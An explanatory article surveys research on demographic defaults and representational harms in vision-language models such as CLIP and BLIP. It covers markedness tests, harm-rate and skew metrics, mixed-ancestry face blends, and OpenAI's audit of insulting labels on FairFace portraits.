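# Demographic defaults in vision-language models and how their harms fall on different groups

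## How vision-language models work and how harm to groups is measured

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that learns from images and text together. Some match photographs with captions, some answer questions about pictures, and some produce pictures from written requests. Most of their training material comes from the web, so they learn the names of objects and also how people are depicted and described there. A model may treat one kind of person as just "a person" and attach a race or a gender to everyone else. It may also give insulting labels to some faces more often than to others. A model's demographic default is the kind of person it assumes, depicts or leaves unlabelled when nobody has specified one. Researchers have tested for such defaults and the harms associated with them since 2021.

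The simplest of these systems are matching models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP takes an image and a set of texts and computes how well each text fits the image, but it does not generate text or images. A visual assistant takes an image and a question and replies in sentences. Typically, one network turns the image into numbers, and a language model then builds the reply word by word, with each new word depending on the ones before it. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes this design in captioning systems, which preceded visual assistants and whose most often cited use is describing images to blind and low-vision people. An image generator produces a picture from text. Many generators start from random noise and remove it in small steps, with the user's prompt guiding each step. The early versions of Stable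 Diffusion, a widely used open generator, processed prompts with CLIP's text encoder.

Defaults appear differently in each type of model. In a matching model, the default is the text that lies closest to a face. In an assistant, it shows in which traits the reply mentions and which it omits. An image generator has to give a person a skin colour and an apparent age, even when the prompt says only "a person".

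### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs collected from public sources on the internet, without having anyone label the images for the purpose. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, a list built up from the words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

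The model trains on batches of 32,768 picture-caption pairs. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. All the embeddings have the same length, so pictures and captions can be compared directly. The program scores every picture in the batch against every caption. Of these scores, 32,768 belong to pictures and captions that really occurred together, and a little over a billion belong to mismatches. The program then adjusts both encoders slightly to raise the matching scores and lower the others. This is called contrastive training because it moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Radford and colleagues went through the whole collection 32 times.

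The score in each cell is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, a measure of how closely two arrows point the same way:

cos(v, e) = (v · e) / (|v| |e|)

It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. To get from scores to probabilities, the program divides each score s by a small number τ, the temperature, and compares exponentials:

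probability of caption j for image i = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

The penalty for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability of its true caption. Each caption has a similar penalty, based on the probability of its true image among all the images. Training lowers the average of the image and caption penalties.

Because of the temperature, very small differences in the embedding space can decide which word the model assigns to a face. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor at 100, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. At that setting, if one text has a similarity of 0.26 with a photograph and the only other text has 0.25, the first text gets 73% of the probability.

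Once trained, the model can sort images into categories it was not trained to sort, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a list of labels and puts each into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." CLIP embeds the sentences and the image, then picks the label whose sentence is most similar to the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million hand-labelled examples.

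Zero-shot classification, however, forces the model to choose from the labels the user supplies. The probabilities across those labels add up to one, so some label always comes out on top, even when none fits. The model can label a face "thief" only if the researcher put that word on the list. The wording of the labels also affects the results. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the photo sentence instead of the bare label. Any rate of insulting labels therefore depends on both the model and the list, and a comparison between two models means little unless both were tested with the same list.

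CLIP receives no separate record of anyone's race or gender during training. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) point out in *Data Matters Most*, a comparison of CLIP with its open reproduction OpenCLIP, that social associations can therefore enter only through the text. If caption writers mention race for some people and omit it for others, the model learns from the omission as well.

### Marked and unmarked groups

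Linguists call this kind of asymmetry markedness. In English, *lioness* is the marked term because its ending restricts it to females. *Lion*, the unmarked term, has no such ending and can mean either a male or any member of the species, so a visitor who has seen only lionesses can still truthfully report having seen lions.

The idea of markedness began in grammar, where the English plural is marked by its *-s* and the singular, which has no ending, is unmarked. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) describes how the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss extended the idea beyond grammar in 1963 and the linguist Linda Waugh applied it to social categories in 1982. Waugh observed that masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender, and that American texts usually leave out the race of White people but often give the race of others. In this sense, a group is marked when a text names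 its race, gender or age, and unmarked when the text refers to its members simply as people.

Cheng and colleagues turned the idea into a test for language models. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions of imagined people from 15 combinations of race and gender, then looked for words that appeared significantly more often for a marked group than for the unmarked one. Many of these words were flattering. GPT-4, for example, described a Black woman with "strength and resilience" in her eyes. A search for hostile words would have missed this pattern, though the praise still stereotypes her. Someone must decide before the test which group is unmarked. Cheng and colleagues chose White people and men based on earlier research on English-language web data, and they note that the right baseline may differ elsewhere.

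Markedness also applies to images, and *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that CLIP, too, tends to leave White faces unmarked. This is hard to call a harm because each caption may be accurate on its own. If a model captions one picture "a photo of a Black woman" and the next, which shows a White woman, "a photo of a person", the problem is the difference between the captions, and finding it requires comparing them.

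### Kinds of harm

The usual terms for these harms come from Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, presented them in a December 2017 keynote at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her explanation that an allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Her hypothetical example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. By her definition, a system does representational harm when it helps keep certain groups in a lower position because of who they are, whether or not anyone loses a resource.

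Representational harm includes denigration, stereotyping and erasure. Denigration is an offensive or dehumanising label or depiction. The standard example, which Crawford used, is Google Photos labelling Black people as "gorillas". On a Microsoft Research podcast (2018), Crawford illustrated stereotyping with image searches for "CEO", which returned rows of White men in suits. The first woman to appear was often a Barbie doll. Erasure is a failure to recognise people or the things associated with them. Wang and colleagues imagine a captioning system that mentions a paintbrush only when the person holding it has light skin, so its captions would fail to identify a darker-skinned painter as a painter.

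*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists Crawford's forms of representational harm as stereotyping, under-representation, denigration, recognition and ex-nomination. Recognition here means that a system works less accurately for some people. Ex-nomination is the critic Roland Barthes's term for how a dominant group goes unnamed and so passes for the norm. It describes markedness from the side of the group that benefits, and including it in the list means that the awkward case of the two captions counts as a harm.

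Representational and allocative harms overlap in practice. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for names associated with Black people brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association is a representational harm, and if an employer sees the advertisement and drops the applicant, it also leads to an allocative one. But researchers have often assumed this link without measuring it. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that 21% gave allocative harm as a motive, while only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They recommend treating representational harms as harmful in their own right, which seems sounder because an insult can harm someone even if they don't lose a job.

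The definitions leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of "harm" for both what a system does and the effects in the world. They treat stereotyping, demeaning (their word for denigration) and erasure as things a system does with words, and reserve "harm" for the effects, above all the strengthening of a social hierarchy.

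Corvi and colleagues' definitions are narrower than the old ones. A stereotyping statement presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and treats some trait as a sign of truly belonging; it can be hostile, neutral or admiring. A demeaning statement also sets a group apart and lowers its standing, but makes no claim about what a real member is like. An erasing statement treats socially important differences as if they did not exist, as when someone denies that bisexuality exists. The definitions were written for systems that produce language, so they fit a bare label on a photograph less neatly than a sentence. Their main distinction still applies, because nearly all tests of vision-language models count outputs, and testers infer the effect on viewers or on the people in the pictures.

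Some outputs are also much easier to count than others. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers can find a demeaning word by reading the caption alone, but need an independent record of what the image contains to find an omission. For this reason, research on insults began earlier than research on omissions.

### Harm rate and skew

Suppose a researcher has a set of face photographs, each assigned to a group, and a list of labels of which some are insulting. The basic quantity is the share of each group's photographs that receive an insulting label; call it p_A for group A and p_B for group B. Al Sahili and colleagues report two summaries of these shares. The harm rate ignores the groups:

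harm rate = (images with a harmful label) / (all images)

The skew, which they call Max Skew, is the relative gap between the two groups:

skew = max( |p_A − p_B| / p_B , |p_B − p_A| / p_A )

The larger fraction is always the one with the smaller share as its denominator, so the skew equals the larger share divided by the smaller, minus one. A skew of 0 means that both groups receive the label equally often, and a skew of 1 means that one group receives it twice as often as the other. With more than two groups, Al Sahili and colleagues average the skew over every pair. Seven racial categories make 21 pairs, and a high average may come from large skews in only a few of them.

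Take three imaginary systems, tested on two groups of equal size:

| System | Insulted in group 1 | Insulted in group 2 | Skew | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 8% | 0.50 | 10% |
| B | 30% | 29% | 0.03 | 29.5% |
| C | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 0.25% |

System A has a skew of 0.50 (the gap of 4 points divided by 8) and a harm rate of 10% (the average of 12% and 8%). B is the best system by skew and C is by far the worst, but ranking them by harm rate reverses the order. System B's outputs insult nearly a third of people, at almost the same rate in each group. Under system C, members of group 1 are four times as likely to be insulted as the others, but still much less likely than anyone under A or B. Subtracting the shares instead of dividing them produces a third order, with C best (0.3 points), then B (1 point), then A (4 points).

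Skew also becomes unstable when harmful labels are rare. If each group has 1,000 photographs, system C assigns insulting labels to four in the first group and one in the second. One more insulting label in the second group would cut the skew from 3.0 to 1.0, and one fewer would leave it undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. When the harm rate is tiny, a large skew may come from only a handful of pictures.

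The overall rate of harmful labels and the gender skew can also rank real models differently. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, Al Sahili and colleagues found that the larger of their two CLIP models gave a crime-related label to 13% of the portraits, with a gender skew of 0.23. An OpenCLIP model of the same size, trained on two billion pairs from the public LAION collection, did so for 3% of them, with a skew of 2.65. If men and women each make up half of the portraits, those figures imply shares of roughly 14% and 12% for CLIP and 5% and 1% for OpenCLIP. Even the gender that CLIP labeled less often thus received crime labels more than twice as often as the gender that OpenCLIP labeled more often. In their discussion, Al Sahili and colleagues name this OpenCLIP model as the one with the most crime labels, but their results table contradicts that. Neither the rate nor the skew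 can replace the other, and a study that reports only the skew omits how many people received a crime label.

### Whose faces, and who decides the group

Both measures depend on the photographs used. System A's harm rate is 10% only because the groups are equal in size. If the group insulted less often supplied 84% of the photographs, the rate would drop to 8.6% even if the system stayed the same. Some real datasets are this uneven. Crawford described Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard face-recognition dataset, as about 84% White and 79% male.

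FairFace was designed to be demographically balanced. It has 108,501 cropped face photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in seven racial categories (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino) and two genders. Al Sahili and colleagues used the 10,954 images set aside for testing, an average of about 782 for each combination of race and gender. The Chicago Face Database is smaller and more controlled. The psychologists Debbie Ma, Joshua Correll and Bernd Wittenbrink published it in 2015 for experiments on how people judge faces, and its main set now covers 597 people photographed with neutral expressions under the same studio conditions. Differences in background or lighting therefore explain little of the results from the Chicago database but may explain some of those from FairFace, though FairFace's pictures are closer to the photographs people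 actually upload.

The choice of pictures can change which model looks worse. Al Sahili and colleagues repeated their test on PATA, a set of 4,934 photographs of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. CLIP's rate of crime labels fell from 13% to 5%, while OpenCLIP's rose from 3% to 7%.

FairFace and the Chicago Face Database also differ in who decided which group a person belongs to. The people in the Chicago set stated their own race and gender, and independent raters recorded how the faces looked to them. Crowdworkers assigned FairFace's racial categories by looking at the photographs, although Al Sahili and colleagues mistakenly call these categories self-identified. FairFace therefore records perceived race and gender, which may differ from how the person identifies, and annotators do not always agree about race.

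Perceived categories are defensible for testing how a model reacts to appearance, since appearance is all the model has. They are weaker evidence of how it treats members of a group. If crowdworkers labeled someone who identifies as Latino as White, that person counts as White in every FairFace result, and any insult they receive is added to the White total. Wang and colleagues count assigning categories this way as a representational harm because it denies people the opportunity to identify themselves. FairFace's two gender categories also exclude non-binary people, so a test built on them cannot measure how a model treats that group.

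## CLIP and the label "a photo of a person"

CLIP scores texts instead of writing them, but it can still favor a description that omits race by scoring it above every description that names one. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used this to measure marking. They compared the neutral label "a photo of a person" with labels that name a race, a gender or an age, and counted how often the neutral label scored highest for each group of faces.

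They used the 86,744 photographs in FairFace's training set and a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, which at the time made up more than 98% of the CLIP downloads from Transformers, a popular library of models. FairFace labels each face by race, gender and age range, so for each face they compared the neutral label, "a photo of a person", with three sets of labels: seven for race (such as "a photo of a Black person"), two for gender, and nine for age (such as "a photo of a person between 30 and 39 years old"). A face counts as unmarked by race if its cosine similarity with the neutral label is higher than with any of the seven race labels. The same rule applies to gender and age.

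A face counts as marked even if the winning label is incorrect, such as when "a photo of an Indian person" scores highest for a face that FairFace's annotators called Latino. Because FairFace has more photographs of some groups than of others, Wolfe and Caliskan randomly removed photographs from the larger groups until all the groups were the same size, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

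Suppose a photograph shows a woman of about 35 whom the annotators labelled White, and its similarity with "a photo of a person" is 0.262. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Contest | Strongest rival | Its similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | "a photo of a White person" | 0.259 | Unmarked |
| Gender | "a photo of a female person" | 0.268 | Marked |
| Age | "a photo of a person between 30 and 39 years old" | 0.258 | Unmarked |

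The rule depends only on which label scores highest, so a narrow lead counts as much as a large one. If the White label had scored 0.263, this woman would have counted as marked by race. The neutral label doesn't need a majority of the probability. If two of the other race labels had scored 0.255 and the remaining four 0.235, the neutral label would have received only a third of the probability at CLIP's temperature of 0.01, and she would still have counted as unmarked.

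The neutral label also has seven alternatives in the race test but only two in the gender test, so rates can be compared between groups within each test but not between the two tests.

### Who goes unmarked

CLIP ranked the neutral label first for 47.9% of White faces. The rate was just under 17% for Middle Eastern faces, 5.0% or less for Black and Latino faces, and below 1.5% for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces. The default is strong but not universal, since slightly more than half of the White faces got a race label.

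One could object that CLIP has merely picked up how people write captions. People mention what strikes them as unusual, so a caption is more likely to give a banana's color if it is green than if it is yellow. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) reports the same habit in captions that human annotators wrote for photographs. The annotators named the race of 0.03% of the people who appeared White and 0.54% of those who appeared Black. When they did call someone White, the caption also mentioned a person of another race 26.9% of the time. A model trained on captions like these could learn to leave White people's race unstated, even if none of the captions were hostile.

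This is probably where the pattern comes from, and naming someone's race need not insult them. (OpenAI tested separately, in 2021, whether CLIP gives insulting labels to some groups more often.) But the objection doesn't justify the pattern in a tool that people use all over the world. No race is unusual within the test, so the sense of what is unusual comes from the people who wrote the English-language captions. Indian faces are ordinary in India, yet CLIP almost always gave them a label that named their race.

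Models can also mention race or culture where the people who wrote their training captions would not. For 10 of 14 images that *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* discusses, a captioning model used a racial or cultural descriptor although the human captions contained none.

The annotators hardly ever mentioned anyone's race, while CLIP ranked a race label first for at least 95% of Black faces. A true and specific text will often fit an image better than a vague one, so this gap doesn't mean that CLIP exaggerates the captions. On that reasoning, the results for White faces are the ones that need explaining, because "a photo of a White person" is as specific as "a photo of a Black person", but CLIP ranked it below "a photo of a person" for nearly half of the White faces.

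CLIP left 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women unmarked by gender. It left 57.9% of people in their thirties and 56.1% of those in their forties unmarked by age, compared with 6.7% of people over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under ten.

Age and gender interact. Among children aged three to nine, 59.0% of boys and 38.1% of girls were unmarked by gender; among those aged 10 to 19, the figures were 31.1% and 13.3%. Gender labels were most frequent for women in their thirties, 8.5% of whom were unmarked by gender. Among adults, age labels became common earlier for women than for men. Among people in their fifties, 47.4% of men and 25.3% of women were unmarked by age. Among teenagers, boys were unmarked by age less often than girls, at 12.3% and 20.7%.

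Wolfe and Caliskan also compared White men with Black women, following the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term intersectionality to describe how race and sex discrimination combine for Black women. In every age range, CLIP left at least 40% of White men and fewer than 15% of Black women unmarked by race. Among people in their fifties, it left 60.8% of White men and 20.2% of Black women unmarked by age. From age 50 onwards, however, CLIP marked the gender of White men more often than that of Black women.

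Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the biases intensify where race, gender and age meet. Their comparison can't fully support this, because White men and Black women differ in both race and gender, and the paper gives no matching figures for White women or Black men. For race labels, gender may hardly matter. White men in their thirties were unmarked 46.6% of the time, slightly less than White people of all ages and both genders. For age labels, race does seem to matter. The 41-point gap between White men and Black women in their fifties is nearly twice the gap between men and women in general, although it could be the sum of separate race and gender effects.

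### Self-similarity

Wolfe and Caliskan also looked for marking in the images alone, without any labels. They reasoned that if CLIP's embeddings strongly reflect a trait, the faces that share it should lie close together. For a group G of n images with embeddings v₁ to vₙ, they defined self-similarity as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different images:

s(G) = 1 / (n² − n) × Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(v_i, v_j)

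The divisor is the number of pairs, with each pair counted once in each direction. Three images make three pairs, so the divisor is six. If the three similarities were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the self-similarity would be their average, 0.6.

White faces had the lowest self-similarity (0.573), followed by Latino (0.589), Middle Eastern (0.594), Black (0.604), East Asian and Southeast Asian (both 0.623) and Indian faces (0.626). Women's faces were more alike than men's (0.592 against 0.566), and the gap grew from 0.036 for people in their forties to 0.071 for those over 70. Wolfe and Caliskan then split the photographs into 126 groups, each combining race, gender and age. The ten least self-similar groups were all male, and six of them were White.

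These figures measure how tightly a group's images cluster, but they don't identify the cause. Wolfe and Caliskan take tight clustering as a sign that CLIP directs attention to the shared trait. They may be right, but images of children under three, which had the highest figure of any age range (0.692), may cluster because small children look alike. A group's images may also cluster because they have similar backgrounds, lighting or clothes.

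Self-similarity and the label test also sometimes give conflicting results. Latino faces varied slightly more than Middle Eastern ones, but CLIP left Latino faces unmarked far less often. Three of the ten least self-similar groups are Black men, even though CLIP marked nearly all Black faces by race. The faces in a group can evidently vary in the embedding space and still be marked, so the label test is the better evidence of a default.

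### Repeating the test on other faces

Carina Hausladen and colleagues repeated the label test in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, with the same version of CLIP. They used adults from FairFace and UTKFace, another collection of everyday photographs, and 18,000 computer-generated faces that they call CausalFace. A program generated these faces from 100 random points, turning each point into a man and a woman of each of three races (Asian, Black and White). The six people were as alike as possible in everything else, including clothing and background. The program then varied each person's age, smile, pose and lighting. If White faces went unmarked only because of how people had photographed them, the effect should have largely disappeared in CausalFace.

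The paper uses the word "markedness" for the share of faces on which the neutral label wins. Its high "markedness" for White faces therefore means that they are mostly unmarked in the sense used here. These are the shares left unmarked:

| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51% | 54% | 33% |
| Black | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Asian | under 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Men | 3% | 0% | 21% |
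| Women | 7% | 0% | 12% |

The racial default appears in all three sets, and the CausalFace result makes it unlikely that backgrounds or poses cause it. The gender result is much less secure, because UTKFace is the only set in which men went unmarked more often than women.

The FairFace figures for gender are also hard to reconcile with Wolfe and Caliskan's earlier study. Hausladen and colleagues compared the neutral label only with the label of the face's own group, so it should win at least as often as it did against Wolfe and Caliskan's longer list, which included that label. It did for White faces, winning 54% of the time compared with 47.9% in the earlier study, but it never won for gender. Leaving out people under 20 explains some of the difference, but in the earlier study the neutral label won for 8.5% of women even in their thirties, the group for which it won least often. The most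 likely reason is that the two teams worded the gender labels differently. If so, the gap between men and women may also depend on the wording.

Hausladen and colleagues also compared the raw similarity of the CausalFace faces with neutral texts such as "a photo of a person". Asian women's faces scored highest and Black men's lowest, so White men are not the closest match to CLIP's "person", even though White faces are its "default". White faces go unmarked because "a White person" often fits them no better than "a person" does, whereas "an Asian person" fits an Asian face much better. A search for "a photo of a person" ranks pictures by raw similarity, so among these faces it would favour Asian women and put Black men last.

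### Faces of mixed ancestry

*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) used computer-blended faces to study how CLIP labels a face that lies between two groups. Hypodescent is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to whichever of their parents' groups has the lower status. In the United States it is also known as the one-drop rule, and it helped to expand slavery and enforce segregation. OpenAI's own tests had led Wolfe and colleagues to suspect that CLIP might have learned it. In those tests, CLIP gave the White label to only 58.3% of the faces that FairFace's annotators called White, but gave the matching label to 91.3% of the faces in the other six categories.

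The researchers blended photographs of people in the Chicago Face Database who identified as Black, Asian or Latino with photographs of White people of the same gender. Each blend moved from one face to the other in steps of 5%, giving a series of 21 images, including the two originals. They made 1,000 series for each of the six combinations of race and gender, or 126,000 images. For each image, they checked whether CLIP rated it more similar to the minority label or the White label. If CLIP favored neither label, it should match about half of the midpoint images to each.

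| Blend | Took the minority label at the midpoint | Took it when only 25% of the blend came from the minority face |
|---|---|---|
| Asian-White women | 89.1% | 52.7% |
| Latina-White women | 75.8% | 50.3% |
| Black-White women | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Asian-White men | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Latino-White men | 45.2% | 19.9% |
| Black-White men | 53.8% | 10.8% |

The women's results fit hypodescent well. Even when three quarters of the blend came from a White woman, CLIP gave more than half of the Asian-White faces the Asian label. The men's results mostly don't fit it, since CLIP leaned slightly towards the White label for Asian-White and Latino-White men.

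The midpoint is halfway between two lists of numbers inside the program that blends the faces, and a face at that point may not look equally mixed to people. This matters for the Black-White men, whose share fell from 67.5% one step before the midpoint to 42.5% one step after it. It matters much less for the Asian-White women, whose share was still 84.6% one step past the midpoint.

In experiments with human viewers, Arnold Ho and colleagues found stronger hypodescent for men's faces than for women's, the reverse of CLIP's pattern. Wolfe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that CLIP could be more sensitive to signs of race in women because web captions describe women's looks more often than men's.

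As the faces changed from Black to White, their average similarity to the Black label fell steadily, while their average similarity to the White label stayed almost flat and close to that for "a photo of a person". In all six combinations, similarity to the White label varied less than similarity to the minority label, with a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.010 compared with 0.013 to 0.028. CLIP thus assigns a face to a minority group when its similarity to that group's label exceeds its nearly constant similarity to the White label, and otherwise labels it White.

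Wolfe and colleagues support this with correlations across the 21,000 images of each combination. Similarity to the White label correlated with similarity to the neutral label at 0.60 to 0.82, compared with only 0.11 to 0.40 for the minority labels. Some of this difference comes from the design, because blending makes similarity to the minority label vary widely, and similarity to the neutral label cannot vary with it. But blending should have made similarity to the White label vary widely too, and it didn't.

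The choice between two labels also leaves out the description many people of mixed ancestry would choose for themselves. When Wolfe and colleagues added "mixed race" to the Black-White men's series, it had a higher average similarity to the intermediate faces than either the Black or the White label. This weakens the comparison with a strict one-drop rule. But the similarity of "mixed race" was higher towards the Black end of the series and lower towards the White end, much like that of the Black label. If CLIP were detecting a mixture, the similarity would have peaked at the midpoint.

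The study also tested whether the minority labels go together with unpleasant associations. Wolfe and colleagues compared each face's embedding v with a set A of 25 unpleasant words (such as "poison" and "prison") and a set B of 25 pleasant ones (such as "peace" and "rainbow"):

d(v) = (average cos(v, a) over A − average cos(v, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(v, x) over all 50 words)

A positive d means the face lies nearer to the unpleasant words. In a check on 900 photographs of all kinds, the measure's scores correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings of pleasantness.

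In the Black-White series, faces more similar to the Black label tended to be closer to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. The corresponding correlation was negative in the Asian-White series (−0.43 for men and −0.22 for women) and almost zero in the Latino-White series. CLIP can therefore mark a group by race without associating it with unpleasant words. Among the women's blends, it applied the Asian label most readily, even though similarity to that label went with pleasant words. Wolfe and colleagues connect this to the "model minority" stereotype, under which Asian Americans are praised but can still be treated as outsiders.

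### Who counts as American

In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) adapted experiments in which the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji had found that Americans unconsciously associate being American with being White. They tested CLIP and two later models, SLIP and BLIP. SLIP is a variant of CLIP with a much smaller training set, and BLIP can write text as well as match it with images. The faces again came from the Chicago Face Database, where everyone pictured was recruited in the United States.

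One test used eight words for an in-group, such as "we" and "ourselves", and eight for an out-group, such as "they" and "others". It measured which group of faces lay closer to the "we" words and expressed the difference in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. White faces lay closer to the "we" words than Asian faces did in all three models, by 0.46 to 0.64. The results for Black and Latino faces were less consistent. CLIP showed no difference between White and Black faces, and in SLIP, Latino faces lay closer to the "we" words than White faces did. The paper's summary presents White people as closer to the in-group than all three other groups, which is more than these results support.

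The results for immigration were more consistent across the models. Asian and Latino faces lay much closer than White faces to "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America", with a difference of more than 1 in every model. For Black faces, the difference was large in BLIP, small in CLIP and absent in SLIP. White faces lay closer to the description of a patriotic person in all nine comparisons, although one difference was not statistically significant. In CLIP and BLIP, however, the faces of the other groups lay closer than White faces to the text about someone who treats people of all races equally.

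Wolfe and Caliskan also had the models pick the faces that best fitted "a photo of someone who lives in" each American state. The states' racial make-up in the census accounted for 74% of the variation in CLIP's choices. The selections contained more Black and Asian faces than the census would predict, and Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that this reflects attitudes as well as population. However, each of the four racial groups made up a quarter of the available faces, so even a random selection would have contained a higher share of Asian faces than the population of nearly every state.

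### From similarity scores to outputs

Wolfe and Caliskan also examined what the models produce, because similarity scores alone don't show how the models behave. Users don't see how close a face lies to the word "we", and a product built on CLIP may never compare a face with "a photo of a person".

Shown each face and asked, "Is this person an American?", BLIP answered yes for 96.7% of the White people, 68.5% of the Black people, 61.1% of the Latino people and 2.8% of the Asian people. A photograph can't show whether someone is American, so a careful system would have declined to guess. When asked which state the person lived in, BLIP named an American state for every White person but answered "China" for 53.2% of the Asian people. It placed about 91% of the Latino people in California or New York but had called only 61% of them American, so living in the country evidently wasn't enough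 for BLIP to label someone American.

BLIP's captions are the closest parallel to the label test, because the model could leave race out without being offered a neutral label. Wolfe and Caliskan generated captions at five settings of a parameter that controls how varied the wording can be. Across these settings, the captions mentioned the race of Asian people between 13% and 37% of the time and that of Black people between 2% and 18% of the time. They never mentioned the race of a White person, and they gave a race for Latino people only when misdescribing them as Asian or Black. When they mentioned race, the captions nearly always called Black people "African American", but they called Asian people "Asian", never "Asian American". A few captions called Asian and Latina women "oriental", a word many people find offensive.

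The captions support the claim that White is BLIP's default, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Most captions of Asian and Black people didn't mention race. In CLIP's label test, where a race label was always available, the model chose one for at least 95% of the Asian and Black people.

To generate images, Wolfe and Caliskan combined CLIP with VQGAN, a program that repeatedly alters a picture to increase the similarity CLIP computes between it and a text. They started from the photographs in the Chicago database, used the text "an American person", and measured the brightness of a small square on the forehead. Over the first 80 steps, brightness rose by 35% for Black people, 20.4% for Latino people and 13% for Asian people. Later steps added American flags, bald eagles and long blonde hair.

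The program also lightened White faces, by 15.7%, more than it lightened Asian faces. Some of the change may therefore come from a general tendency to brighten pictures rather than from the word "American". The experiment had no comparison text, such as "a person", to separate the two effects. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two commercial image generators, uses prompts for "a person" with no nationality.

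Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) answer the objection more systematically in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. They tested whether bias in the embeddings predicts bias in what a search returns, using two sizes of CLIP and BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP. In one experiment, they used 1,000 face images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. For each image they calculated the pleasantness score d, this time counting nearness to pleasant words as positive. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-fitting sentences from about 20,000 of the form "This is the word happy", and averaged people's pleasantness ratings of the words in those sentences. Finally, they measured how well the two rankings of the images agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

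The average correlation was 0.83 across eight experiments of this kind and 114 analyses. Some analyses were baselines, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words, but the four experiments that linked groups with pleasantness gave similar averages, from 0.78 to 0.91. Their weakest results included BLIP-2's correlations for Asian men (0.51) and Black men (0.53) when text naming the group was used to retrieve pictures.

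This only partly answers the objection. The score and the search use the same embeddings and the same cosine similarity, so a fairly high correlation is expected. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully establish causation. They also measured pleasantness, not marking, and most of their correlations compare images or texts within one group. A high correlation within a group doesn't mean that the group fares worse than others. But the results do show that the embedding score isn't an artefact of the 50 or so words a researcher chooses, because it predicts which words the search returns from a list of 20,000.

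One of the baselines tested how well texts that name a group retrieve faces from that group. In BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for "Black women" but only 0.53 for "White women". Ghate and colleagues suggest that people usually call a White woman simply a woman, so the models have few captions from which to learn the phrase "White woman". If so, leaving a group unmarked slightly disadvantages that group too, because searches that explicitly name White women work less well.

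The high correlations apply to models that people use to search or label images without further training. Ghate and colleagues cite earlier studies of models fine-tuned for a particular task, in which bias in the embeddings predicted bias in the results only weakly or inconsistently. A company that retrains CLIP for a product would therefore have to test the finished product for bias.

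## Insulting labels on faces: OpenAI's test of CLIP and its repetitions

OpenAI tested whether CLIP gives people insulting labels, and which people receive them, in *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021). The researchers ran 10,000 FairFace photographs through ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP than the one in the "a photo of a person" test. Of the 21 possible labels, 14 combined a race with a gender, four were animal labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP assigned each face the label it scored as the best match.

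FairFace's portraits show a face and little else, so nothing in them could justify calling anyone a thief. Every crime or animal label therefore counts as an error. These are the shares of each group's faces that received one:

| Faces | Crime label | Animal label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
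| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

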